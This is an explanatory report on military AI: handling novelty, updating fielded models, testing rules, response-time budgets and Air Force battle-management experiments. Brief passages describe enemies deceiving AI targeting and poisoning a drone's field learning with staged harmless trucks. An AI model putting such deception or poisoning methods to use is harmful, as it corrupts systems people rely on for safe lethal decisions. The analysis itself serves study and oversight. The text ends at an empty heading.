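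This rule fails for really novel contacts. Engineers calibrate a model's confidence on data like its training data, and Canal and colleagues point out that a high novelty score means the model has little information about the right answer. The model's estimate of 1 percent or 10 percent is then unreliable, so contacts with high novelty scores need a separate rule.

Canal and colleagues also warn that "out-of-distribution" is generally ill-defined unless someone specifies the expected shifts. The 80 percent catch rate therefore applies only to the kinds of unfamiliar contact in the test. An enemy who learns which kinds the detector misses can send more of them, and the catch rate will fall even though the software hasn't changed.

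### How DARPA tested responses to novelty

Before DARPA's SAIL-ON programme, the researchers who built an AI system often also chose the surprises they tested it on. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include the programme's manager, reports that DARPA split these jobs between ten teams that built agents and six that evaluated them, with a firewall between the two groups. The tests used Monopoly, Minecraft, a game like Angry Birds, image recognition and several other tasks, including a military one. By the end of the programme, each agent had to handle eight types of novelty. In chess, for example, these would range from a wider board to a new way of winning.

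In each trial, an agent began with ordinary games or images. At some point the evaluators introduced a novelty without telling the agent and kept it in place for the rest of the trial. A baseline program with no means of handling novelty went through the same trial for comparison.

The evaluators scored detection and performance separately. For detection, they counted the trials in which the agent reported novelty only after it had appeared, the trials with a false alarm before that, and the number of games the agent needed to notice. One performance measure divided the agent's results after the change by the baseline's results before it. Another divided the agent's results after the change by the sum of the agent's and the baseline's results after the change. Suppose the baseline wins 60 percent of games before the change and 32 percent after it, while the agent wins 48 percent after it.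 The first measure is 48/60, or 0.8, so the agent has kept 80 percent of normal performance. The second is 48/(48 + 32), or 0.6, and a score of 0.5 would mean the agent only matched the baseline.

A bad detector can score well by guessing in a test where novelty is common, because an alarm raised at random will sometimes come just after a real change and count as a correct detection. When Musliner and colleagues removed a detector that raised alarms semi-randomly, their agent had fewer false alarms but also fewer correct detections.

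Holder and colleagues give no programme-wide scores in their overview, but one team has published its Monopoly results. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports an independent evaluation in which the team's agent played trials of 100 games against three baseline players. The agent won 76 percent of games when nothing had changed. With the hardest changes to how the game represented things, it won 82 percent of games, although it detected the novelty in only 32 percent of trials. With the hardest new classes of object, it detected the novelty more often, in 48 percent of trials, but won only 29 percent of games, close to the 25 percent expected of one of four equal players. With the same new classes, the best competing agent won 43 percent of games, although no competitor detected the novelty in more than 24 percent of trials.

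Those figures fit one of the programme's main lessons, that performance after a change doesn't depend directly on detecting it. Holder and colleagues report that some agents were resilient because their methods didn't rely on the details that changed. Identifying the kind of novelty didn't significantly help agents adapt either. This supports investing in generalisation as well as detectors, at least where the worst result of a wrong guess is a lost game.

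Holder and colleagues report that people still did better than the agents on *NovPhy* (2023), a test of physical reasoning in which the novelties change how objects behave.

Some results from games will not carry over to war. An agent in a 100-game trial can lose several games while it works out what has changed. It can also experiment, and *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (2023) notes that some novelties may appear only after an agent takes a particular action in a particular state. In Monopoly, the agent might waste a turn on an experiment, but a drone that flies closer to a strange vehicle to see how it reacts may be lost or may start a fight.

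### Novelty in current models and in drones

Newer language models still have trouble with changed conditions. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested seven models that carry out computing tasks by typing commands. They took a successful attempt at a task and identified a condition it relied on, such as being able to save files in a certain folder. They then removed that condition without telling the model, and checked that the task was still possible.

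On the largest of three test sets, with 140 pairs of tasks, average success fell from 84.1 percent on the original tasks to 53.4 percent on the changed ones. Models that did better on the original tasks did not always adapt better. GPT-5.4-mini beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks, 94.5 percent to 89.4, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash did better on the changed ones, 74.2 percent to 61.9.

The models sometimes noticed a change but did not adapt to it. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised the novelty in about 80 percent of attempts, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5 percent of attempts and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1 percent. Weaker models more often retried an approach that had already failed, as the simulated agent did when it kept sending aircraft. When the researchers told the models exactly what had changed, the models recovered about 72 percent of the lost performance on average. Most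 of the difficulty therefore lay in finding and diagnosing the change, but some remained even when the models knew about it.

The size of the drop depends on how Singh and colleagues chose the changes. They kept only changes that defeated the original solution, so an average change in the real world would cause a smaller drop. They also kept only changes that GPT-5.5 overcame at least once, which excluded the hardest cases. Nobody was trying to deceive the models, and the researchers say their results don't establish reliable adaptation in open-ended use.

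The evidence on vision and drones is much thinner. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a targeting model that learned in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert, but this is an example scenario, not a measured failure of a fielded drone. The paper also describes a less obvious problem, in which engineers train a weapon on many landscapes but test and adjust it only in temperate Europe. Repeated adjustment could then fit the weapon to Europe and make it worse in the tropics, even though its training data included them. Militaries rarely publish error rates for their drones, so outsiders can't tell how common either problem is.

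### Do larger models reduce the problem?

A model trained on more varied data should encounter fewer situations that are new to it. The field has shifted from models with fixed categories, which tend to be brittle, to models that learn from massive amounts of web data, according to *Open-World Vision*, a workshop at the leading computer-vision conference CVPR. A general model's training data may include trucks in snow, trucks with improvised armour and trucks in pieces. In the study by Singh and colleagues, GPT-5.5 had the highest success rate on the changed tasks in two of the three test sets, and came within 0.2 percentage points of the best in the third.

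Training on ordinary tasks alone prepares a model for changed tasks less well than training that includes them. When Singh and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, additional training on ordinary tasks, its success rate rose from 36.3 to 56.9 percent on familiar tasks but only from 7.1 to 11.1 percent on changed ones. When changed tasks made up half of the training set, success on new changed tasks reached 27.6 percent, with almost no loss on familiar ones. The benefit was smaller on a separate, harder test set, where success on changed tasks rose from 2.7 to 4.1 percent. Training on changed tasks seems to help most when the new changes are similar to those the model has practiced.

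An adversary has a reason to look for situations the system has never seen. *A Systems Approach to Achieving the Benefits of Artificial Intelligence* (Pearson, Jolley and Evans, 2018), a paper on British defence, lists opponents who deliberately deceive AI as an open research question and notes that they might use AI to do it. Strong average performance does not protect a system from such opponents. Go programs can play at a superhuman level, yet Holder and colleagues cite opponents who beat them with a cyclic pattern of play that the programs handle badly. Military models lack the fixed rules and unlimited practice games available in Go.

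A large model is less useful if the drone can't run it onboard. Pearson and colleagues note that tactical operations have to work with limited computing hardware and a contested radio spectrum. A small drone may have to use a reduced version of the model, and it can't count on reaching the full version by radio.

The adversary's advantage also has limits, because deception takes time and effort. Marines who have to somersault for 300 metres, or creep forward under a box, aren't moving quickly or shooting. A more capable model can force the enemy into slower and more laborious tricks, even if it always has some weaknesses. Larger models probably reduce the novelty that comes from weather, terrain and unusual civilian vehicles. There is much less reason to expect them to eliminate the novelty an enemy creates on purpose, since the enemy can look for whatever the current model gets wrong.

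### When nobody can answer in time

Deferring works only if a person can answer before the decision is due. The truck is twenty seconds from the road, so the patrol drone couldn't wait forty seconds for approval even with its link restored. Referrals can also pile up. In the example with 90 referrals, the operator has an hour's work spread over a day, which is manageable. If 30 of those contacts appear in the same minute, the last will wait about 20 minutes for an answer. An enemy attack is likely to produce such a burst of unfamiliar contacts.

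There may also be too little time for a person to decide. After US Patriot air-defence batteries in automated mode shot down two friendly aircraft in the Iraq war in 2003, the army required a human order for each launch, and the accidents stopped. Clark and McLemore (2019), in *The Devil You Know*, doubt that the army could have made this change if Iraq's forces had posed a greater threat. When AI acts too fast for people to follow, they advise trusting it only with what it has been trained to do. But a system may enter an unfamiliar situation without anyone sending it there, as in their example of an aircraft trained to fly through open sky that ends up in crowded airspace.

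If nobody can answer, the system has to follow a default that someone chose earlier. Doing nothing is also a default, and it can be the worst one, as when the drone gives no warning about a truck full of explosives. Designers therefore have to compare the harm each default would cause if the unfamiliar object were harmless with the harm it would cause if the object were dangerous. Warning the convoy is a good default because a false warning usually causes only a short delay. It becomes a worse one if the detector raises dozens of false alarms a day and the drivers stop paying attention, or if the enemy learns to stop the convoy with scrap metal.

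Chadwick and colleagues give an agent 1 point for destroying the target, 0 for failing and losing an aircraft, and half a point for aborting the mission. To maximize its average score, the agent should abort whenever its chance of success is below 50 percent. If an abort earned 0.9 points, because the aircraft carried a crew or the target could wait, the agent should continue only if its chance of success was above 90 percent. Commanders are better placed than engineers to choose the score for aborting, but they have to choose it before the mission. The agent still has to detect when its usual estimate of success no longer applies.

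## Can a system adapt and still behave predictably?

Commanders choose thresholds and defaults before a mission to suit the conditions they expect, but conditions change. Engineers can retrain the software to keep up, and some software can retrain itself, but the old test results then describe a version that is no longer in use. Suppose engineers retrain the patrol drone to recognise plated trucks as a threat. It may now flag armoured ambulances too, and an operator who trusted the old version on ambulances has no reason to double-check. A change that makes a system more adaptable can therefore make it less consistent over time.

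### Fixed limits, flexible means

The usual proposal is to fix a system's aims and limits and let it vary its methods. People already rely on one another this way. A fighter pilot can't predict every turn a wingman will make, but can count on the wingman to avoid a collision and stick to the mission.

The US Air Force is applying this idea to its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly with piloted fighters. In the Air & Space Forces Association panel discussion *AI Autonomy in the Fight* (2026), Colonel Timothy Helfrich describes two layers of software. Flight autonomy handles take-off, waypoints and crash avoidance, and rarely changes because the aircraft's airworthiness depends on it. Mission autonomy chooses tactics, but only within what flight autonomy allows. This separation lets engineers change tactics quickly, and Helfrich wants them to do so overnight or between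 sorties. He calls human control of the decision to use lethal force a "red line".

A separate program can enforce such limits by checking each command. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) explains a method in which the program predicts what would happen if the aircraft switched to a prepared escape manoeuvre, and overrides any command that would leave it without a safe escape. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flight tests of a program that gradually blends in a backup controller to keep a jet within its limits. The human pilot flying the jet deliberately tried to break the limits, and the program passed all 14 test points. This result is encouraging, but the sample is small. A program that failed one time in ten would still pass 14 independent tests in a row about 23 percent of the time.

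Fixed limits work best on quantities such as altitude, speed or position, which the system can measure without using the software that is changing. A rule such as "never attack an ambulance" depends on the system recognising an ambulance. If an update alters the recognition software, the limit changes in practice even though its wording stays the same. A cruder limit, such as a ban on releasing weapons outside a marked area, still holds after the update but protects only the ambulances outside that area.

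A system can also confuse its users while staying within its limits. On the same panel, Shannon Pallone of the US Space Force described removing automation from one system because the battle managers couldn't understand its answers. She would put it back once they could explain its recommendations to their own bosses. By contrast, pilots working with the uncrewed jets at first wanted a lot of information about each jet on their cockpit tablets, but asked for less with practice. An update can undo some of the familiarity they gained.

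In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) questions how far reliability should be the standard. He accepts it for software that identifies vehicles, because someone can check the answer. But when software predicts an enemy's intentions or proposes a plan, nobody knows the right answer in advance. In those cases, Pfaff would treat adaptation as normal and have commanders check in each decision cycle whether the system's reasoning still fits the situation. This suits planning software whose users can reject a bad plan. It is less helpful for approving a weapon, because officials must decide before the weapon has gone through any decision cycles in combat.

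### Frozen, updated or learning in the field

| Arrangement | Testing | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | Once, before fielding | The world changes and the model becomes outdated; an enemy has time to study its weaknesses |
| Periodic tested updates | Before each release | An update adds new errors; units run different versions; everyone waits for the next release |
| Learning in the field | Before fielding, but not after each lesson | The model forgets old skills or learns false lessons; copies drift apart |

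Freezing a model preserves its decision rule but not its accuracy. A drone with a frozen model will treat farm trucks the same way all year, even if the enemy starts moving fighters in them in June.

A system that learns in the field can respond to change sooner, but it may lose older skills. A neural network stores all its skills in one shared set of numbers, called weights, which training on new examples adjusts. If that training includes no old examples, the network can get worse at what it learned before, a problem engineers call catastrophic forgetting. A drone that spends the winter learning to recognise trucks in snow may get worse at recognising them in mud. Mixing old examples into the training reduces the problem, but a small drone may lack the storage and computing power for this. Testers also need to keep the old test cases, because testing the drone only in snow won't show whether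 it has got worse in mud.

Data poisoning is the deliberate planting of misleading examples in the data a model learns from. An enemy can do this in the field because it controls part of what the sensors see. If harmless plated trucks pass a convoy every day for a month, a drone that learns from experience may conclude that plated trucks are harmless. That conclusion may be correct, or the enemy may have sent the trucks to teach it. Sharing lessons across the fleet keeps the drones behaving alike, but it also spreads any false lesson to all of them.

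Even without an enemy, the drone may rarely get feedback on whether it was right. If it warns the convoy and the drivers take another road, nobody learns what the truck was carrying. Flight control suits field learning much better, because sensors measure the actual roll moments after the software commands one. Lockheed Martin advertises a "learn-on-the-fly" flight control system that it has flown on a test aircraft, and says the next version will correct control errors through online learning. This is the company's own claim, and it applies to handling an aircraft, not recognising targets.

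### How a better model can make a team worse

Periodic updates avoid some of these dangers, but a tested update can still introduce errors. Suppose a recognition model is right on 900 of 1,000 test cases. An update fixes 60 of its 100 errors and creates 30 new ones, which leaves 70 errors and raises accuracy from 90 to 93 percent. A tester who looks only at accuracy would miss that the model has gone from wrong to right, or right to wrong, on 9 percent of cases, and that 43 percent of its errors are new to its users.

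An update's effect on an operator depends on how well they knew the old version. An operator who accepts every answer misses 100 errors before the update and 70 after it. An operator who had learned to catch all 100 old errors goes from missing none to missing 30, if the new errors are in cases where they trust the model. An operator who caught half of the old errors breaks even, missing 50 before the update and 50 after it (20 old and 30 new). On these assumptions, the update hurts the operators who knew the old version best, at least until they learn the new one.

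*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) introduced a compatibility score to measure this problem. The score is the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right. In the example, it is 870/900, or about 97 percent. An update that fixed 30 errors and created none would reach the same 93 percent accuracy with a compatibility score of 100 percent.

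The researchers paid online workers to label boxes as defective or not, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80 percent of the time. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Workers could also have the correct answer computed, but they earned nothing for it. Accepting all of Marvin's advice would earn zero on average, so workers could profit only by learning when Marvin failed, for example on blue squares. The true labels were random, so nobody could get better at the task itself.

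Halfway through 150 rounds, some workers received an update that made Marvin 85 percent accurate. Teams did better when the new errors were a subset of the old ones, such as only small blue squares. When the update made Marvin fail on objects it used to get right, teams did worse than with no update.

Bansal and colleagues also tested models that predict reoffending, loan default and death in hospital. For each task, they trained one model on 200 examples and an updated version on 5,000. Performance improved every time, but compatibility scores ranged from only 40 to 76 percent. Updates to fielded systems would rarely add so much data, so these scores may be lower than usual. Penalizing new errors during training raised compatibility, with little loss of performance at first and more as compatibility increased further.

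The workers in the box experiment got feedback after every round. Soldiers often get it late or never, so they would probably need longer to adjust, though a good briefing on what had changed could help.

Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, tailored the training penalty to individual users. This improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by around 20 percent on average and by up to 300 percent for some users. Tailoring a system to individual users would be awkward for an army, because crews rotate and commanders want every copy of a system to make the same decision.

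### Rapid change on the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for research. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reports that AI agents flew it 12 times between 1 and 16 December 2022. The agents came from AFRL's own programme and DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme. Engineers could switch between algorithms in minutes, and AFRL's team could update an agent using flight data and fly it again within hours.

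Air Combat Evolution later staged the first dogfights between an AI-flown jet and a piloted one. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) gives totals of 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. DefenseScoop (2024) repeats both figures from a Department of Defense update, so both accounts rest on official figures. It places the flights between December 2022 and September 2023. The 21 flights shouldn't be added to the laboratory's 12, because the December campaign served both programmes.

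The changes average nearly 4,800 lines per flight, but lines of code are a poor measure of how much an AI agent's behaviour changed. Retraining can greatly change how a neural network behaves without altering any code, and changing thousands of lines may not affect the agent's decisions.

Several safeguards made this pace possible. According to The Air Current, the aircraft has a system of "safety trips" that monitors more than 200 limits. Engineers first proved it in the late 1990s and left it unchanged when they installed the AI. An official on the laboratory's programme says this system let updated agents fly within hours without airworthiness problems. Safety pilots on board could also disengage the AI, though Kohler writes that they never had to during the dogfights. The team started with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet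 of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

These tests are good evidence that engineers can change an AI pilot quickly without losing the aircraft, but they provide little evidence about whether a changed system would still recognise the right target. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A's tests lack real-world sensors, contested environments and non-cooperative adversaries. The X-62A also carries a safety pilot, which a small drone in combat does not have.

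### Updates during the war in Ukraine

Ukrainian developers updated the Delta battlefield software while units were using it in combat. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, writes that updates arrived in days rather than months and added features for combining data and recognising targets automatically. She doesn't say how many updates there were or how many errors they introduced, so her account is evidence that fast updating is possible, but not of how safe it was.

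The X-62A engineers worked even faster, but they had a prepared test range and a separate safety system. Delta's users are at war and may be the first to discover a fault. However, Delta is only a decision aid, and the same update schedule would be riskier for a weapon that selects its own targets.

Kreps warns that shorter deployment cycles leave less time for training and for testing under jamming or deception. She recommends that every AI-assisted recommendation include a record of the model version, the threshold and the supporting evidence. Without such a record, investigators may be unable to tell whether two units disagreed because they saw different things or because one was running an older version of the software.

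### What US rules require after a change

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 allows updates to a weapon, but any change after its initial operational tests, however small, must go through appropriate testing to check that it hasn't degraded critical safety features. Testers must look for new operating states, such as a new search mode, and test each one. If an update changes how the weapon moves between states, the whole system may need another operational test. Before fielding, officials must also see evidence that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

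A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those covered by the earlier approval. The directive doesn't define how much retraining counts as a substantial difference. The waiver for urgent military need covers the senior review but not the separate testing requirements.

An update like the one in the worked example could keep its safety features, improve accuracy and meet these rules, yet still surprise experienced operators. The directive requires current training and continued monitoring, but it doesn't specifically require testers to count the errors that are new to users. Learning in the field is harder to fit within these rules. If each lesson counts as a change to the system, the department would have to test after every lesson or approve in advance a range within which the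 weapon may learn.

No successor to the 2023 text is public, but the department has tightened one related practice. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, since 8 September 2026, people must review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. Development teams must also record which models and versions they used to write or test software.

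### Does slow approval cost lives?

Delaying an update can kill people if the old version misses threats that the new one would stop. In a speech reported in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that war is changing faster than "the process to support it". On 28 September 2026 he signed a memo to field defences against drones faster. In it, he tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo also allows interim approvals when testing suggests that the risk is low or manageable.

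Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth, in a June letter about the rewriting of Directive 3000.09, that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that allies might then restrict American use of their bases. Adversaries could provoke such incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems. If he is right, a flaw that rarely matters in ordinary use could matter much more once an enemy finds it.

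A calculation can show when testing is worth the delay. Suppose testing an update takes three weeks, and an untested update has a 5 percent chance of containing a flaw that would kill 50 people before anyone withdrew it. If testing would catch 80 percent of such flaws, it would prevent two deaths on average (0.05 × 50 × 0.8). The delay is worthwhile if having the update three weeks sooner would save fewer than two lives. Having it sooner might save no one at a quiet base, but could save dozens of people in a city under nightly drone attack.

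The case for speed is therefore strongest for defences under heavy attack, and weaker for a weapon that hunts vehicles, where a new error may kill people who posed no threat. The case also depends on what causes the delay. Hegseth's memo targets delays in network connection permits, radio frequency access, and safety and legal reviews. Waiting for a radio frequency does not test whether an update works, so the department can shorten that wait without losing evidence of safety.

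The memo also stops the services from repeating a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. But a retrained model can be documented as the same system and still make different mistakes, so someone has to compare its decisions with the old version's before deciding that the change is immaterial.

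Releasing an update to a few units first limits the harm from a flaw, though a small trial may miss rare errors and temporarily leaves units running different versions. Faster testing helps more. If automated tests could catch the same flaws overnight, skipping them would make sense only if one night's delay would lead to more than two deaths. Helfrich's programme already runs its software thousands of times in simulation before flying it, but a simulated enemy uses only the tricks its programmers gave it.

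## How fast must a system respond?

Shortening the wait for software updates can save lives over a period of weeks. During an engagement, a system may have less than a minute to respond, and the speed of its software often makes little difference to whether it acts in time.

### Six stages of a response

The table breaks a response into six stages, with invented times for a base that defends itself against a small drone.

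| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | A radar or camera picks up an object and follows it long enough to rule out noise | 6 s |
| Identification | Software works out whether it is a bird, a friendly drone or a hostile one | 10 s |
| Decision | Software picks a response | 1 s |
| Approval | An operator reads the recommendation and agrees | 12 s |
| Action | The defence tries to stop the drone | 10 s |
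| Confirmation | Sensors check whether it worked | 5 s |

The response time ends with the action, after 39 seconds. Confirmation takes another 5 seconds, for a total of 44, and matters because a second attempt is needed if the first fails.

Specialists divide the work slightly differently. RUSI (2024), a London defence institute, splits identification into classification and discrimination. *New Generation of Counter UAS Systems*, a NATO research paper on small drones, warns that even after deciding to intervene, defenders may struggle to find an effective way to do so.

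Making the decision software ten times faster reduces the total only from 44 seconds to 43.1. Halving the approval time would save six seconds, more than the entire decision stage takes. In general, if a stage takes a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times faster, the new total is 1 − f + f/s of the old one, a rule known as Amdahl's law.

Speeding up one stage sometimes saves no time. If a rescue helicopter needs 15 minutes to start up, and planners spend 12 of those minutes choosing a route, software that chooses the route in one minute won't let the helicopter take off any sooner. A faster stage can also just lengthen the queue for the next one. An operator who takes 12 seconds per approval can handle five a minute, however many recommendations the software makes.

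### Two time budgets

The time a system has to respond is roughly the distance at which sensors first detect a threat, divided by the threat's speed. A radar company executive quoted in Inside Unmanned Systems' *C-UAS* says drones can approach at 45 miles per hour, or about 20 metres a second. At that speed, a drone first detected 1 km away would arrive in about 50 seconds.

The 44-second sequence fits with six seconds to spare. A second attempt would add at least 15 seconds for action and confirmation, for a total of at least 59. Detecting the drone 200 metres farther out would add ten seconds to the budget, just enough for that second attempt.

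A missile flying at 900 metres a second and first seen at 25 km leaves about 28 seconds to respond. The sequence in the table would take 16 seconds too long. Removing the approval stage would still leave 32 seconds of work, so this defence would also need faster sensing, identification or action. Detecting the missile one kilometre farther away would add only 1.1 seconds, compared with 50 seconds for the drone.

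Small drones partly make up for their low speed by being hard to see. *A Methodology for Countering Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, from JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power, predicts that defenders will detect them later than larger aircraft and have significantly less time to react. It suggests that approval procedures may need to be faster, or that commanders may have to delegate the decision. JAPCC's *Defensive Counter-Air Operations* adds that short-range drones may take off well inside the area that sensors cover. A drone launched 400 metres away leaves defenders 20 seconds at most, so finding it before take-off is very valuable.

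Planning tasks allow much more time. Staff who reroute aircraft from a damaged base may have minutes before fuel becomes a problem, and a supply officer arranging next week's convoys has days. Saving 20 seconds would help neither much, but it would double the time available to the patrol drone's convoy. "The speed of the warfighter" therefore has no single value. A useful requirement would specify the task, its deadline and the share of cases that must meet it. An average isn't enough, because a missile defence that averages 20 seconds but takes 35 in one case out of ten will respond too late in that case.

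### When is another second worth it?

A longer look usually makes identification more accurate, but each additional second helps less. Another second is worth taking if it prevents more expected harm from mistakes than the delay causes.

Suppose a system misidentifies 16 percent of objects after one second, and each further second halves that rate. Each second of delay adds 1 point of harm. The table compares a mistake that causes 5 points of harm, such as needlessly stopping a convoy for a few minutes, with one that causes 200, such as shooting down a friendly aircraft.

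| Extra second | Misidentification falls | Harm avoided, 5-point mistake | Harm avoided, 200-point mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 16% to 8% | 0.4 | 16 |
| Third | 8% to 4% | 0.2 | 8 |
| Fourth | 4% to 2% | 0.1 | 4 |
| Fifth | 2% to 1% | 0.05 | 2 |
| Sixth | 1% to 0.5% | 0.025 | 1 |

The system should act after one second if a mistake would be minor, because the loss from a second look would outweigh the benefit. If a mistake would be serious, it should look for five seconds, and a sixth would bring no net benefit.

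Stopping the convoy by mistake does little harm, mainly because the drivers can undo it. They can stop at once while the drone keeps looking, then drive on if the truck proves harmless. Nobody can undo the loss of the aircraft, but holding fire can be just as irreversible for a ship facing a missile. Its designers therefore have to weigh two irreversible mistakes against each other.

The harm from delay also rarely builds up evenly. It may be close to zero until the last moment at which an action can still succeed, and then very high. The base in the first example could use its six spare seconds for identification with little harm, as long as no other stage ran late.

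More time helps only if it brings new information. A good decoy seen from the same angle may look just as convincing after ten seconds as after one.

### Computing on a small drone

A drone's computer limits what its software can do in the time available. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) reports that the best object-detection models for small onboard computers perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. Models that reason about what they see are far too slow for combat on such hardware. A drone flying at 20 metres a second travels two metres if a model takes a tenth of a second to run, and 100 metres if it takes five seconds.

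Sending the drone's pictures to a larger computer elsewhere would take extra time, even over a working link. The small expendable drones most common in Ukraine can't carry as much computing power as a bigger aircraft, and every added sensor adds weight and needs more power and processing.

Designers can still give a small computer a narrow job. Steckler mentions a Ukrainian company that sells AI guidance modules for $300 per drone. He also cites a CSIS finding that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent, though the strikes remain imprecise. Determining whether a vehicle is already wrecked or a person is a combatant takes a more sophisticated model. Onboard processors are improving, so the gap may narrow.

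### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has tested whether AI can speed up planning in a series of two-week experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software teams from private companies and the Air Force build tools for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, and test the tools in simulated battles in Las Vegas.

In the first experiment, in April 2025, five teams worked with American and Canadian battle managers. The teams' tools listed the actions that were possible, permitted and desirable in response to an object, from attack to rescue or resupply. In an official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, Henley (2025) says the tools cut average decision time seven-fold, with machine errors "on par with human error". The battle managers worked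 through one scenario unaided and then a similar one with the software, so practice may explain part of the gain.

In July 2025, seven teams built tools that chose the best available weapon for a target. The official account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the tools made recommendations in under ten seconds, with accuracy again on par with people's. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need nearly 17 hours to read them all. If the software ranked its solutions, the officer might read only the first few, but then most of the 6,000 would add little.

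Officials gave different figures for the speed gain. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, said the recommendations came 16 times faster, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Major General Robert Claude said the software took about eight seconds and people about 16 minutes, which makes the software about 120 times faster. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the software was 400 times faster per plan, since it produced ten plans and the people three. Some of the difference may depend on whether timing ends when the software lists its options or when a person picks one.

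General Claude also said that not all the machine-made plans were viable. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gives the example of a plan that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather. A battle manager told DefenseScoop that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message. General Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left too little time to build in checks, and expected later versions to do better. According to Henley, a single change to one tool would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 percent.

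Checking for subtle errors can use up the time that the software saves. If an officer needs two minutes to check each of the ten plans, checking them all takes 20 minutes, which is longer than people took to write three plans. The officer could stop at the first workable plan, and human plans need checking too, so the fair comparison is how long each method takes to produce a plan that someone is prepared to carry out.

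### What "valid" meant

The third experiment, in September 2025, produced the best-known figures. Six companies and an Air Force team worked with American, Canadian and British personnel on complete courses of action, or sequences of steps to achieve a commander's aim. The problems included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) quotes Ohlund as saying that machine recommendations were "up to 90% faster" and that the best tool's solutions were 97 percent viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options met that standard.

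The speed figures are slightly inconsistent. If "90% faster" means taking 90 percent less time, 19 minutes becomes 1.9 minutes, but Ohlund also says the systems needed less than one minute. The difference doesn't matter to a planner with an hour to spare, and both figures are far below 19 minutes.

The validity figures are harder to interpret. Henley doesn't define "valid", give the number of plans, or say who judged them. The tools considered risk, fuel, timing, routes and the mix of forces, so "valid" probably meant that an expert found a plan feasible on those points. Nobody carried the plans out against a real enemy, so the figures can't show whether they would have worked. Organisers introduced weather effects by hand, as airfield closures or delays, because the simulation couldn't fully include them. The 97 percent is therefore little evidence that the best tool would have avoided the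 earlier mistake with the infrared weapon.

The comparison also favours the machines because it sets the best tool's 97 percent against the 48 percent of typical human performance. Henley gives no figure for the other tools. Such a large gap is unlikely to be due to chance, even if each side produced only 25 plans, and the test conditions are a more plausible explanation.

Ohlund described those conditions in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems involving several services, put them under stress and allowed them one hour. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. Both people and software received about 20 pages of briefing material. But the company behind the 97 percent tool had cleaned up the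 data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The reported planning times exclude this work, which someone would have to repeat in war whenever the data arrived in a new form.

The result is still useful, because people forgot or misremembered details under pressure, while the best software kept track of all of them. A tool that produces a reasonable first draft in a minute could help a tired staff, and one lieutenant who took part described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions". But none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, and writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. If all 13 steps took equally long and ran one after another, cutting the time for this one by 90 percent would shorten the whole process by about 7 percent.

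In May 2026 the Air Force tried to speed up several steps together, in an experiment that combined tools for identifying objects, matching capabilities to them and generating courses of action. Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*, quotes Ohlund as reporting a significant acceleration before the data analysis was complete. Approval may remain a bottleneck. According to Edwards (2026), in *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment*, the Air Force's battle managers have no authority to execute space or cyber operations, so someone else has to authorise those parts of a plan however quickly they prepare it.

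### Does the faster side win?

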